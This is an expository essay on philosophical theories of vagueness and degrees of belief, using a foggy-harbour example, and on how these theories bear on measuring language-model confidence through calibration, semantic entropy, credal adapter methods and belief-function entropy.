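The two attitudes differ mainly in how they combine. In Wright's example, a man slowly loses his hair and gains weight. Suppose that, just from looking, you are 0.6 confident that he weighs more than 220 pounds and 0.6 confident that he has fewer than 7,000 hairs. If the two are independent, you should be only 0.36 confident that both are true. Now suppose he is borderline fat and borderline bald, and you are hesitantly inclined to call him fat and equally inclined to call him bald. You would probably be just as inclined to call him fat and bald, and nobody would think you irrational. Schiffer therefore sets vagueness-related belief in a sentence with "and" to the lower of the values for its two parts. Ana's value is 0.5 for all three test sentences, including the contradiction.

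This is also an objection to epistemicism. If fatness and baldness had hidden boundaries, all four claims about the man would be uncertain matters of fact, and we should multiply in every case. The gap widens quickly as the number of claims grows. For ten independent borderline claims at 0.5 each, multiplying gives about 0.001. An epistemicist could reply that people fail to multiply because they wrongly assume there is no boundary, so their habits are no guide to what is rational. Wright's later paper gives this reply some support by describing a person who has become an epistemicist, always multiplies, and still seems to understand words like "bald" perfectly well.

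#### Objections to Schiffer

MacFarlane finds the idea of a second kind of partial belief compelling but thinks Schiffer's rules for it are wrong. Suppose that Tek is taller than Tim, that both are borderline tall, and that your vagueness-related beliefs are 0.5 for Tek and 0.4 for Tim. By the rule for "and", you should believe to degree 0.4 that both men are tall, and also to degree 0.4 that Tim is tall and Tek isn't. But Tim is shorter, so anyone who counts him as tall has to count Tek as tall too. The same objection applies to Smith's theory, which uses the same rule.

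The rules can also conflict when a person faces both ignorance and vagueness. Schiffer says a person's degrees of ordinary and vagueness-related belief in a claim and its negation should add up to 1. MacFarlane imagines someone who is unsure how much hair Frank has and how tall Mary is.

| Degree of belief | Frank is bald | Mary is tall | Frank is bald and Mary is tall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, in the claim | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
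| Ordinary, in its negation | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Vagueness-related, in the claim | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Vagueness-related, in its negation | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

In the last column, the ordinary beliefs follow the rules of probability. The vagueness-related belief in the claim is the lower of the two values in its row, and the one in the negation is the higher. The total should be 1 but comes to 0.97. This may be only a fault in the details, but Schiffer needs rules that work because he uses them to distinguish the two kinds of belief.

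Schiffer uses the special attitude to explain what a borderline case is. It is, roughly, a case in which a person's concept could lead her, in ideal conditions, to have a vagueness-related partial belief. Wright's main objection is a dilemma. If the concept produces the attitude, then something about the concept already makes it vague, and the attitude is only an effect. If the concept doesn't produce it, the attitude could also occur in cases that aren't borderline. A neurological disorder might give someone a vagueness-related partial belief that it will snow tomorrow, and that wouldn't make snow tomorrow a borderline case. Wright doesn't think this refutes every psychological account of vagueness, but says that it needs a clear response.

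Wright also describes a man who never has half-hearted opinions. The man calls a borderline shade red with complete conviction and may later contradict himself just as firmly. He still seems to understand the word "red". If he does, people can grasp a vague concept without any tendency towards the attitude Schiffer describes, even if that attitude is common.

### Indecision about where to draw the line

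MacFarlane's own theory starts from how we talk about borderline cases. Suppose we know Miguel's height and he is borderline tall. It sounds wrong to say "Miguel might be tall" or "Miguel is probably tall", because that suggests we don't know his height. It sounds fine to say "we could count Miguel as tall" or "I can't decide whether to count him as tall". But if we really don't know whether Miguel is taller than a certain pole, because we can't see clearly, we say that he might be, not that we could count him as taller.

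MacFarlane concludes that Ana is undecided about a practical matter, where to draw the line for "foggy", rather than uncertain about anything. He uses Barker's pairs of a state of the world and a set of thresholds, but rejects Barker's assumption that the thresholds are a further fact about the world. In MacFarlane's theory, a set of thresholds represents a fully detailed plan for using words. A person's actual plans leave many thresholds open.

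This theory also explains the sorites. Every fully detailed plan draws the line for fog somewhere, so we can accept that some metre separates fog from its absence even though there is no fact about which one, just as a class can agree that somebody ate the cookies without agreeing on who did. The second premise is tempting because we seldom have a good reason to adopt a plan that is exact to the metre. Sometimes we do, as when official maps of Britain counted a summit as a mountain only if it reached 1,000 feet. In the film that MacFarlane mentions, Welsh villagers carry earth up their local hill to bring it up to that height.

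The parts of the theory described here don't give Ana's attitude a number. She is undecided about "it is foggy" and about "it is foggy and the pier is long". She rejects "it is foggy and it is not foggy", because no detailed plan makes it true. MacFarlane also considers plans that are indifferent between several thresholds. If we allowed these plans, a claim could have a third value between true and false, and "it is foggy or it is not foggy" might no longer be true. He thinks indecision alone is enough to explain vagueness, so he doesn't need these plans.

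An epistemicist might try to explain the examples differently. We usually say "might" because we lack the relevant measurement, so the word suggests that we lack it. But this doesn't explain why "we could count him as tall" sounds so natural, since it wouldn't be up to us if a hidden fact settled the matter.

A harder problem is that practical reasons can be the wrong kind of reason for believing something. If somebody offers Ana £100 to count 1,000 metres as foggy, she has a good reason to do so, but she doesn't seem to have any new reason to think that it is foggy. An answer would have to explain what it means to treat a thing as red or tall, and how to evaluate plans for doing so, which Williams (2016) examines in *Vagueness as Indecision*. MacFarlane could reply that he means joint plans. A bribe might change how Ana talks, but it gives her listeners no reason to draw the line in the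 same place.

### The answers side by side

The table assumes that both of Ana's claims are exactly in the middle of the borderline region, and that where the line for "long" falls is independent of where the line for "foggy" falls.

| Theory | "It is foggy" | "It is foggy and it is not foggy" | "It is foggy and the pier is long" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Field | 0 | 0 | 0 |
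| Smith | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Schiffer | 0.5, of the vagueness-related kind | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| MacFarlane | No number: undecided | Rejected | No number: undecided |

The sentence about the pier is a better test than the simple claim, because three of the theories give the simple claim 0.5. People seem about as willing to accept two borderline claims together as either alone, which counts in favour of Smith and Schiffer. MacFarlane's theory can accommodate this too, since being undecided about two things doesn't make people more inclined to reject the pair.

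The contradiction is harder for Smith and Schiffer. Some people may accept 0.5 for it, and Égré and Spector cite research suggesting that a speaker may apply both "tall" and "not tall" to the same borderline person on the same occasion. But the rule that gives the contradiction 0.5 also gives the wrong result for Tek and Tim. Smith and Schiffer face a related problem with "or". They give "it is foggy or it is not foggy" only 0.5, but Keefe points out that we are strongly inclined to agree when someone calls a patch between red and orange "red or orange". Field gives full credence to "it is foggy or it is not foggy", and epistemicists and MacFarlane also accept it. So none of the five theories fits every ordinary reaction, unless MacFarlane's does by assigning no numbers.

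### Words, the world or a third kind

All five theories agree that Ana has no doubt about the visibility. They disagree about whether anything else is left for her to doubt.

On an epistemicist view, there is also a fact about where the boundary of "foggy" lies, and she doesn't know it. Her doubt is about language, but it is still ordinary ignorance. Lawry (2015), in *Borderlines and Probabilities of Borderlines*, argues that vagueness can't be only ignorance. Probabilities can represent uncertainty about how other people use "short". But someone who knows Ethel's exact height may be certain that Ethel is borderline short, which leaves no ignorance for a probability to represent.

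Smith's view comes closest to putting vagueness in the world, since Ana's 0.5 matches how true the claim is. Wright remarks that nobody seems to have defended a fully general theory of vagueness as a feature of the world. Field says Ana shouldn't have any doubt, because there is nothing to speculate about. Schiffer's answer is the clearest example of a third kind. Field (2016), in *Vagueness, partial belief, and logic*, sums up Schiffer's position as the thesis that vagueness is a psychological phenomenon.

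The indecision MacFarlane describes is about words, but it isn't ignorance of any fact about them. This account fits fog very well. It fits less well in a case Williams describes, where it is indeterminate whether Alpha will survive as a later person, Omega. Alpha cares only about himself, and by making a small sacrifice now, he could greatly benefit Omega. He has to decide whether to make it, and choosing how to use the word "survive" seems a strange way to find out what is in his interest.

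The theories also differ over what would remove Ana's doubt. She and the person asking could agree that anything up to 1,000 metres counts as foggy. For MacFarlane, that settles the matter as long as they keep to the agreement. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore have argued that stipulating a threshold turns an ordinary word into a technical term with a new meaning. If they are right, Ana can answer a question about the new term, but she is no closer to settling whether it is foggy in the ordinary sense.

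## Vague answers in measures of model confidence

Suppose a model has a harbour record that gives the visibility as exactly 1,000 metres. A user asks in ordinary English what the morning was like, and the model answers "It was foggy" with a confidence of 0.5. To check the model's calibration, someone has to mark that answer right or wrong, and the right mark depends on the theory of vagueness.

Calibration concerns many answers, so suppose a model gives 100. Each answer applies a different vague word, such as "foggy", "tall" or "bald", to a case in the middle of that word's borderline region, and the model gives each answer a confidence of 0.5.

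| Theory | How many of the 100 answers are right | Verdict on 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | Perhaps about half, but nobody can know | Possibly perfect, but impossible to check |
| Smith | Each is half true, so the average is 0.5 | Perfect |
| Schiffer | The 0.5 isn't a forecast of how many are right | Calibration doesn't apply |
| Field | None is determinately true | Too high; it should be 0 |
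| MacFarlane | It depends on where speakers decide to draw the lines | Meaningless until they decide |

The epistemicist's verdict depends on how varied the words in the answers are. If all 100 answers said that 1,000 metres was foggy, their correctness would depend on the same hidden boundary, so they would be all right or all wrong. The success rate would be 1 or 0, and a confidence of 0.5 would differ from it by 0.5 in either case.

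### Labels from people who disagree

Test sets usually avoid this dispute by having people label the answers and taking the majority's label as correct. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) shows that this can penalise a model whose confidence matches people's judgements. Suppose 60% of people would call a certain morning foggy, and a model gives "foggy" a confidence of 0.6. The answer counts as right because it is the majority's label. Over many such questions, the model's accuracy is 100% and its average confidence is 60%, so it has a calibration error of 0.4. To remove the error, the model would have to give each of these answers a confidence of 1.

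*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem in methods that adjust a model's confidence after training. Fitting these methods to majority labels can produce confidence that looks well calibrated in the usual tests but is far from the actual spread of the annotators' labels. Fitting them to the spread works better. One annotator's label per example was enough, presumably because individual labels reproduce the spread over many examples.

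*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) gives an idea of the size of the effect in educational assessment. Annotators agreed unanimously on 1,887 decisions and split two to one on 213. Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, had a calibration error of 0.051 on the unanimous decisions and 0.209 on the split ones, and its AUROC fell from 0.876 to 0.620. But a model that always chose the majority's label with a confidence of two thirds would have an error of 0.33 on the split decisions, even though its confidence would exactly match the annotators' two-to-one split. So Haiku's higher error doesn't show how much of its confidence was misplaced.

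Researchers can at least check a model's confidence against the spread of labels, but this tests a different claim, that a randomly chosen annotator would say "foggy". Ana might know that exactly 60% of people would say so and still be undecided about whether to say it herself. Annotators also disagree because some are careless or lack information, so the spread doesn't measure vagueness alone.

### One number for ignorance and indecision

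P(True), the probability that a model gives to the label "true" for a proposed answer, also combines them. Suppose a model judges the claim "It is foggy" after one prompt that gives the visibility as 1,000 metres, as in Ana's case, and after another that gives 300 and 3,000 metres as equally likely, as in Ben's. The model could reasonably give "true" a probability of 0.5 in both cases, although measuring the visibility would help only in the second.

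In *Breaking the Chains of Probability*, Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026) asked four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o, to score a statement's truth, indeterminacy and falsity from 0 to 1, instead of giving a single number. They told the models in one prompt that the three scores needn't add up to 1, and in another that they must. Their example of ignorance was "The number of stars in the universe is even", and their example of vagueness was "John is 1.75 meters tall, therefore John is tall". Each model scored each statement five times with each prompt.

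| Average score | Ignorance | Vagueness |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.160 | 0.562 |
| Indeterminacy | 0.865 | 0.345 |
| Falsity | 0.280 | 0.242 |
| Indeterminacy when the scores had to add up to 1 | 0.482 | 0.305 |

The models' scores separated the two statements, though the gap in indeterminacy shrank from 0.52 to 0.18 when the scores had to add up to 1. This is doubtful evidence that the models distinguish ignorance from vagueness, because the prompt defined indeterminacy as how far the truth value is "unknown, undetermined, or inherently uncertain", which covers both. "This sentence is false" also scored 0.865 on indeterminacy, although more information wouldn't help anyone decide whether it is true. On Field's view, a borderline claim should score very high on indeterminacy, but the example of vagueness had the lowest score of the five kinds of statement tested. The models may have considered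 1.75 metres fairly tall, and the experiment can't rule this out because it tested only one statement of each kind. The models are also several generations old now.

### Vague words for confidence

A model can also answer "It was probably foggy". "Foggy" is vague about the weather, while "probably" is vague about the model's confidence. An answer can be vague in only one of these ways. "The visibility was probably below 1 km" is vague only about the model's confidence, and "I am 90% sure it was foggy" is vague only about the weather.

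Confidence words can be vague. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), "possible" was also the word that language models interpreted most differently from one another. When the models translated words into numbers and back, most were consistent, but a few did no better than chance. Asking for an explanation made each model's answers more uniform but increased the differences between models.

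Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, argue that expressions of confidence should have ranges instead of single numbers. They asked native speakers of seven languages to read answers with different expressions of confidence. For each answer, the readers gave a lower and an upper limit for how likely the AI seemed to think the answer was to be right. The average range was 22 percentage points wide in Italian, 23 in English and 29 in Hindi. The researchers then fitted a probability curve to the ranges for each expression, using a procedure that favours curves inside those ranges. If ten readers all answered 40% to 60%, a very narrow curve around 50% would fit as well as a wider one within that range. The width of the curve may therefore reflect disagreement between readers more than the vagueness each reader reported.

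Interpreting "probably" better would help a user work out how sure the model is, but not what conditions would make "It was foggy" true.

### How models use vague words

In the oldest relevant experiment, *Finding Fuzziness in Neural Network Models of Language Processing*, Misra and Rayz (2021) tested a RoBERTa model trained to judge entailment on 13,410 pairs of sentences. Each pair combined a temperature with one of the words "freezing", "cold", "cool", "warm" and "hot". The model's entailment probabilities generally rose and fell gradually with temperature, but they were noisy. For "It is 70 degrees in the living room", the probability was 0.928 for "cool", 0.902 for "warm" and 0.713 for "hot". At 50°C, the model gave "cold" a higher probability than "hot". Misra and Rayz warn that these probabilities aren't degrees of truth. A small entailment model produces the same kind of output when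 it groups answers for semantic entropy.

*Evaluating statistical language models as pragmatic reasoners* (Lipkin, Wong and colleagues, 2023) compared a model with people in a tug-of-war scenario where players have an average strength of 50. For sentences such as "Jack is strong", 60 people set a slider to the threshold they thought the speaker meant. The researchers compared their answers with the probabilities that code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, gave to thresholds from 0 to 100. The two distributions were similar for "strong" and "very strong", but not for half of the sentences with "not", and the model's thresholds for "weak" were too high. The researchers had set the spread of the model's probabilities using human answers to other sentences, so the match in spread is weaker evidence than the match in position. Each person gave a single threshold, so the human distribution shows how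 much people disagreed, not how undecided each person was.

Later models also differ from people in how wide a range of cases they describe with a vague word. *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) compared how people and models chose among "a few", "some", "many" and "most". The middle half of people's uses of "many" covered 30 points on the study's scale, compared with 20 for the models. A model that uses a word more narrowly than its users do will vary less in borderline cases, even when it has no more information about the facts.

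*Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (Tabach, 2026) tests how a model acts on vague words. Claude Haiku 4.5 received instructions such as "Architects should spend slightly more time on innovation" and had to set a percentage. Tabach tried ten words, from "slightly" to "drastically", in 6,620 runs. With no starting percentage in the prompt and the temperature at 0, the ten words produced only five different medians. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all gave 50%, "moderately" gave 45%, and "dramatically" and "drastically" gave 70%. At a temperature of 0.7, the answers varied more, but the ten words still produced only six different medians.

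The starting percentage usually mattered more than the word. From 75%, the median was 80% for every word. From 89%, with the temperature at 0, "considerably", "substantially" and "significantly" produced no change in any of their 30 runs, while "drastically" produced a change in 28.

The result doesn't establish that the model misunderstands the words. Tabach tested one model, asked only for increases and had no comparison with people, who might also treat "slightly" and "mildly" alike. Tabach also didn't test an instruction without an intensity word, so 50% may just be the model's default for any increase. All 30 runs of "slightly" at a temperature of 0 gave 50%, which shows that a vague instruction can produce a very consistent number, but this agreement isn't evidence that "slightly more" means 50%.

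Legal interpretation is closer to the fog example, because courts have to decide whether a word covers a disputed case. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) examines the practice of asking models yes-or-no questions about the ordinary meaning of legal terms, and cites evidence that the answers depend heavily on how the question is phrased. That would make a single P(True) for a borderline claim hard to interpret even if everyone agreed on a theory of vagueness. None of these experiments measured a model's confidence in two borderline claims joined by "and", where the theories differ most clearly.

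### What holds wherever the line falls

Another approach, supervaluationism, considers all the acceptable ways of making a vague word precise instead of looking for a single number. The philosopher Kit Fine developed it in 1975. As *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials* (2025) explains, a statement is "supertrue" if it is true under all of these ways and "superfalse" if it is false under all of them. When visibility is 1,000 metres, "It is foggy" is neither, but "It is foggy or it is not foggy" is supertrue.

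The same idea can give a range of confidence. Suppose the acceptable limits for fog run from 900 to 1,100 metres. For each limit, there is an ordinary probability that the visibility is below it, and the range runs from the lowest of these probabilities to the highest.

| Visibilities the observer thinks equally likely | Limit at 900 m | Limit at 1,100 m | Range for "foggy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m only (Ana) | 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
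| 300 or 3,000 m (Ben) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.5 |
| 300, 1,000 or 3,000 m | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 to 0.67 |

The range distinguishes Ana from Ben, whereas P(True) could be 0.5 for both. Field's credences in a claim and its negation give the same range. Combined claims also get sensible values. "It is foggy and it is not foggy" gets 0 at every limit, and so does "Tim is tall and Tek isn't" when Tek is taller, a case that was a problem for Smith and Schiffer.

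A researcher could get such a range from a model by asking for P(True) several times, stating a different limit each time. This should work for fog, because its limits lie on a scale of metres. It is harder for "blunder", because nobody has a list of the acceptable ways to make that word precise. The range also discards information. Ana's range is 0 to 1 at both 950 and 1,050 metres, although she would probably be more willing to say "foggy" at 950. Giving some limits more weight than others would distinguish the two distances, but averaging over the weights produces Lassiter's single number again, which can be 0.5 for both Ana and Ben.

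### Credal Semantic Commitment

Credal Semantic Commitment, a recent method from *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, applies a similar rule to the answers of language models. It uses five adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained on top of the same fixed model. The adapters differ in size, training settings and sample of training data, so they represent five reasonable ways of finishing the model's training. Each adapter produces its own probabilities for the possible answers.

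The adapters also judge which answers mean the same thing. The program gives each adapter the question and two answers, asks whether the answers agree, and counts a match if the adapter is at least as likely to reply "yes" as "no". Two answers are "surely" the same if all five adapters match them and "possibly" the same if at least one does. The program groups answers only if they are surely the same.

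If *P*ₘ(*c*) is the probability that adapter *m* gives to a meaning *c*, the meaning's lower and upper probabilities are

$$\underline{P}(c) = \min_m P_m(c), \qquad \overline{P}(c) = \max_m \big[P_m(c) + u_m\big].$$

Here *u*ₘ is the probability that adapter *m* gives to answers the program did not write out. Any of these answers could mean *c*, so the upper limit includes them all. The model commits to a meaning only if that meaning's lower probability is higher than the upper probability of every other meaning and at least as high as the largest *u*ₘ. Otherwise it presents every meaning that has not been ruled out.

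In one example, a passage about Diwali is followed by a question about what families make for the event. The five adapters differed on whether the answer should begin with "special" or "Special", so the probability of the lower-case token ranged from 0.029 to 0.938. But all five classified answers such as "special food" and "special holiday meals" as agreeing. The group's lower probability was 0.776 and the largest unexplored probability was 0.224, so the model committed to that group.

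The researchers tested the method with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, on 250 questions in each setting. The ranges below cover the three models.

| Setting | Questions with a commitment | Right when committed | Best answer right, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 31–48% | 91–96% | 74–78% |
| CoQA with the wrong passage | 4–8% | 22–33% | 12–14% |
| TriviaQA without a passage | 24–46% | 95–96% | 56–77% |
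| TriviaQA with a passage | 1–6% | 94–100% | 76–86% |

The method was usually right when it committed, but it rarely committed when the passage was wrong. It also rarely committed on TriviaQA with a passage, largely because the adapters formatted their answers differently and left much of the probability unexplored.

A method can reach high accuracy more easily if it can skip most questions, so it is fairer to compare methods when they answer the same share. When each method answered its most confident 80% of CoQA questions with Gemma-2-9B, 85.0% of this method's answers were right, compared with 77.5% for semantic entropy with an entailment judge. Simply averaging the five adapters gave 84.5%, so most of the gain over semantic entropy seems to come from the adapters, which had been trained on the dataset, and little from the lower and upper probabilities.

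In practice, the rule behaves as if it had a threshold at ½, though the paper presents it as having none. If there is only one rival meaning and nothing is unexplored, the rival's upper probability is 1 minus the leader's lower probability. The leader's lower probability can therefore exceed the rival's upper probability only if it is above ½. On 2,250 test prompts, the rule gave a different decision from a simple cut-off at ½ only nine times.

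#### How far this resembles supervaluation

The five adapters are results of training, and nobody chose them to represent different limits for "fog". Committing only when they all agree is therefore different from accepting only what is true wherever the limit is drawn, although the two rules look similar. The adapters might all use the same limit, or they might disagree because some encode incorrect facts. If all five gave "fog" and "mist" 0.5 each, the method would treat Ana's case and Ben's the same way.

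The method also decides which answers are the same before it computes the probabilities, so disagreement about this doesn't widen the ranges. Suppose all five adapters give "almost clear" 0.4, "fog" 0.3 and "mist" 0.3, with nothing unexplored. The model commits to "fog" and "mist" as a pair at 0.6 if all five adapters match them, but to "almost clear" at 0.4 if one adapter doesn't. A supervaluationist would compute the probabilities separately for each way of grouping the answers, find that the most probable answer changes, and refuse to commit.

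Adapters disagree fairly often about whether two answers are the same. On CoQA with Llama-3.1-8B, the answers to a question formed an average of 2.98 groups when all the adapters had to agree that answers matched, and 1.41 when only one had to. Part of that drop occurs because the looser grouping also joins answers that are linked only through other answers. The researchers use the looser grouping only as a diagnostic. They didn't select questions for vagueness, so these figures don't show how the method handles borderline cases.

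#### The line at one half

The cut-off for counting two answers as the same is sharp. In the example, each adapter might give a "yes" share of 0.51 when asked whether "fog" and "mist" agree. If one adapter's share fell to 0.49, the model would switch from "fog" to "almost clear", although almost nothing had changed. The researchers defend ½ as the point where "yes" becomes more likely than "no". That is a natural cut-off, but it doesn't make answers with shares near ½ clearly the same or clearly different.

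A designer could require the same result for every cut-off from 0.4 to 0.6, but those limits would be sharp too, like the limits of 900 and 1,100 metres for fog. The line between clear and borderline cases is itself vague, which philosophers call higher-order vagueness. Mahtani (2019), in *Vagueness and imprecise credence*, argues that this is a reason to treat the word "credence" as vague and apply supervaluationism to it, instead of representing a person's beliefs by a set of probability functions. This may be because a set has definite members, while the phrase "acceptable way of drawing the line" can itself be vague. But a program that has to decide whether to answer needs a definite cut-off.

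The designer can still choose what the model does when the "yes" share crosses the cutoff. Suppose the model commits to an answer only when a meaning's lower probability is above ½. When the "yes" share falls from 0.51 to 0.49, "fog" and "mist" no longer count as one meaning and no meaning exceeds ½, so the model presents the alternatives instead of switching to "almost clear".

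## Answers that contain one another

A coarse answer can be clear but still hard to score, because it can be right at the same time as a finer one. Suppose a model is asked when the *Titanic* sank and answers "1912" in 97% of runs and "the 1910s" in 1%. Both answers are right, but "1912" entails "the 1910s" and not the other way round. A test of mutual entailment therefore puts them in separate groups, which semantic entropy treats as mutually exclusive.

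The coarser answer is true whenever the finer one is, as with "odd" and "3" for the roll of a die, so a coherent credence in the coarser answer can't be lower. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, give the same reason for the conjunction rule, that "A and B" can't be more probable than "A". If the model's answers follow its credences, its credence in "the 1910s" should be at least 0.98. It answers "the 1910s" only 1% of the time because someone who knows the year will normally give it.

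One solution is to merge such answers. *Addressing Uncertainty in LLMs to Enhance Reliability in Generative AI* (2024) merges two answers if either entails the other, on the grounds that an answer can add detail without changing the relevant information. This works for "1912" and "the 1910s". But "1915" also entails "the 1910s", so the vaguer answer can put "1912" and "1915" in the same group, even though at most one of them is right.

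### Uncertain at what level of detail?

Merging answers changes the entropy by an amount that is easy to calculate. Suppose a fine grouping subdivides the groups of a coarse one. Then

$$H_{\text{fine}} = H_{\text{coarse}} + \sum_g P(g)\,H_g,$$

where *P*(*g*) is the probability of a coarse group *g* and *H*<sub>g</sub> is the entropy of the answers within it. This is the rule that separated string entropy from semantic entropy, applied to any two levels of detail.

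*Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, by Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues, gives the example of a model asked whose coronation William Walton wrote his march "Crown Imperial" for. The sampled answers are "george vi", "george VI", "queen elizabeth ii", "queen elizabeth" and "edward viii". Their probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1, are 0.5 for the first answer and 0.125 for each of the others.

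| Differences that count | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|
| Any difference between strings | 2.00 |
| All except capital letters | 1.55 |
| The same, but with the two Elizabeth answers merged | 1.30 |
| Only king or queen | 0.81 |
| None, since all are British monarchs | 0 |

The two Elizabeth answers together have a probability of 0.25, split evenly, so separating them adds 0.25 × 1 bit to the 1.30. Every row describes the same samples, so we can't say how uncertain the model is until we choose a level of detail.

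There is no natural finest level of detail either. Someone who knows the year of an event but has no idea of the day has zero bits of doubt about the year and 8.5 about the day. Asking for the hour adds 4.6 more. Entropies are therefore hard to compare across questions, because a question answered with a date leaves more room for doubt than one answered with a year. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* sets the level with an adjustable threshold, which requires strict agreement in meaning when it is low and allows broader groups when it is higher.

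### Evidential Semantic Entropy

Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues keep nested answers apart but record that one contains the other. Their program samples five answers and uses an entailment model to check whether each answer entails each of the others. If entailments form a loop, the program merges the answers in the loop two at a time, keeping only the entailments that the two share. The remaining one-way entailments become links between groups. In the example, the program merges the two spellings of George VI and links "queen elizabeth ii" to "queen elizabeth".

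On TriviaQA with a 40-billion-parameter Falcon model, the resulting groups contained an average of 0.004 pairs of answers per question that did not entail each other in both directions, compared with 0.012 for the usual procedure. Both figures are tiny, which supports the view that chains of near-matches are rare among short trivia answers.

The program then lists the possibilities that the sampled answers distinguish: George VI, Elizabeth II, another Elizabeth, Edward VIII and anyone else. Each group corresponds to a set of these possibilities. The set for "Queen elizabeth" contains Elizabeth II and another Elizabeth.

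The next step uses belief functions, which Glenn Shafer set out in 1976 and which have the same mathematical form as Field's credences in borderline claims. They allow probability, here called mass, to belong to a set without being divided among its members. If *c* is a group of answers and Θ is the set of all the possibilities, then

$$m(c) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x), \qquad m(\Theta) = 1 - \sum_{s\ \text{sampled}} P(s \mid x).$$

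Each group gets the total probability of its strings, without rescaling. The probability of all unsampled strings goes to the whole set, because an unsampled string could be another way of saying "George VI" or could name somebody new.

To get a single number, the program divides each mass equally among the members of its set and takes the entropy of the result:

$$B(\theta) = \sum_{A \ni \theta} \frac{m(A)}{|A|}, \qquad \mathrm{EVSE} = -\sum_{\theta} B(\theta)\,\log_2 B(\theta).$$

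Here *θ* is a single possibility and |*A*| is the number of possibilities in the set *A*.

In the example's two scenarios, the sampled answers have the same relative probabilities, but their total probability is 0.8 in the first and 0.4 in the second.

| Possibility | First scenario | Second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| George VI | 0.50 + 0.04 = 0.54 | 0.25 + 0.12 = 0.37 |
| Elizabeth II | 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.19 | 0.05 + 0.025 + 0.12 = 0.195 |
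| Another Elizabeth | 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.09 | 0.025 + 0.12 = 0.145 |
| Edward VIII | 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.14 | 0.05 + 0.12 = 0.17 |
| Anyone else | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Entropy in bits | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The 0.04 and 0.12 are equal fifths of the unsampled probability. Ordinary semantic entropy can't distinguish the scenarios, because rescaling makes their probabilities identical. Its formula gives 1.55 bits for both. The paper prints 2 for both, apparently the entropy of the five strings before the two spellings of George VI are merged. The error doesn't affect the argument, which depends only on the two values being equal.

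"Queen elizabeth" is an example of generality, though the paper describes it as vague. Elizabeth I is clearly a Queen Elizabeth, Edward VIII clearly isn't, and nobody is a borderline case. The method doesn't help with vague words such as "fog" and "mist". Neither entails the other, so the method would treat them as competing answers, as semantic entropy does if its judge classes them as different in meaning.

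Even the entailment is doubtful. Someone who says "Queen Elizabeth" about a coronation march by a twentieth-century composer probably means Elizabeth II, in which case the two answers mean the same thing and should merge. But the speaker could also mean George VI's wife, another Queen Elizabeth, who was crowned beside him in 1937. That answer would be compatible with "George VI".

### Where the improvement comes from

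Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues tested ten models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on four datasets, with 500 questions for each of the 40 combinations. The models answered as briefly as possible. The new measure had a higher AUROC than ordinary semantic entropy in 37 of the 40 combinations, with an average of 0.793 compared with 0.775. It also beat each of six other measures significantly more often than not, although its lead over kernel language entropy was not significant among instruction-tuned models.

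The treatment of nested answers may have contributed little to this improvement. The researchers tried other entropy formulas for the final step, but they never removed the links between groups to measure their effect. One of the four datasets, SVAMP, consists of arithmetic problems with numerical answers, so nested answers should be rare there. The average gain on SVAMP was 0.020, slightly more than the 0.018 on the other three. The probability of the unsampled strings, used alone as a measure of uncertainty, reached an average AUROC of 0.756. So most of the improvement probably comes from accounting for unsampled answers.

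Two of the paper's examples show how this can help. When asked who created the fictional Sergeant Cuff, a Falcon model answered "charles dickens" instead of Wilkie Collins, and its samples all agreed. When asked for the term for how well a heavenly body reflects light, the model correctly answered "albedo", and its samples again agreed. Semantic entropy is zero in both cases. The new measure is 0.47 bits for the wrong answer and 0.28 for the right one, because unsampled strings had a probability of 0.202 in the first case and 0.099 in the second.

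But unsampled strings can also be other wordings of the same answer. Suppose a model's answer is always George VI, worded in one of 50 equally likely ways. Five different samples cover 10% of the probability. The program gives half of the other 90% to "anyone else", which leaves George VI with a probability of 0.55 and produces an entropy of 0.99 bits. The entropy should be 0, because all 50 wordings have the same meaning. Grouping by meaning was supposed to solve this problem. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues recommend their method only for short answers, for a related reason. Every long string is improbable, so a few samples leave nearly all the probability unsampled.

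The tests were also a poor way to judge how the method handles coarse answers. GPT-4o-mini marked an answer right if it meant the same as a reference answer, so a true but less specific answer could count as wrong.

### Equal shares of what?

Equal division adds information that the samples don't contain. In the second scenario, no sampled answer named another Elizabeth (the paper's example is Elizabeth Tudor, who died about three centuries before Walton was born), yet "another Elizabeth" gets 0.145 and "anyone else" gets 0.12.

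The shares also depend on how finely we divide the remainder, even if we learn nothing new about the model or the coronation. If "anyone else" becomes two possibilities, "another king" and "anyone else who isn't a king", the total rises from five possibilities to six, and each gets 0.10 of the unsampled probability instead of 0.12. George VI falls from 0.37 to 0.35, and the entropy rises from 2.20 bits to 2.42. If the remainder becomes 96 possibilities, George VI falls to about 0.26 and the entropy rises to 5.4 bits.

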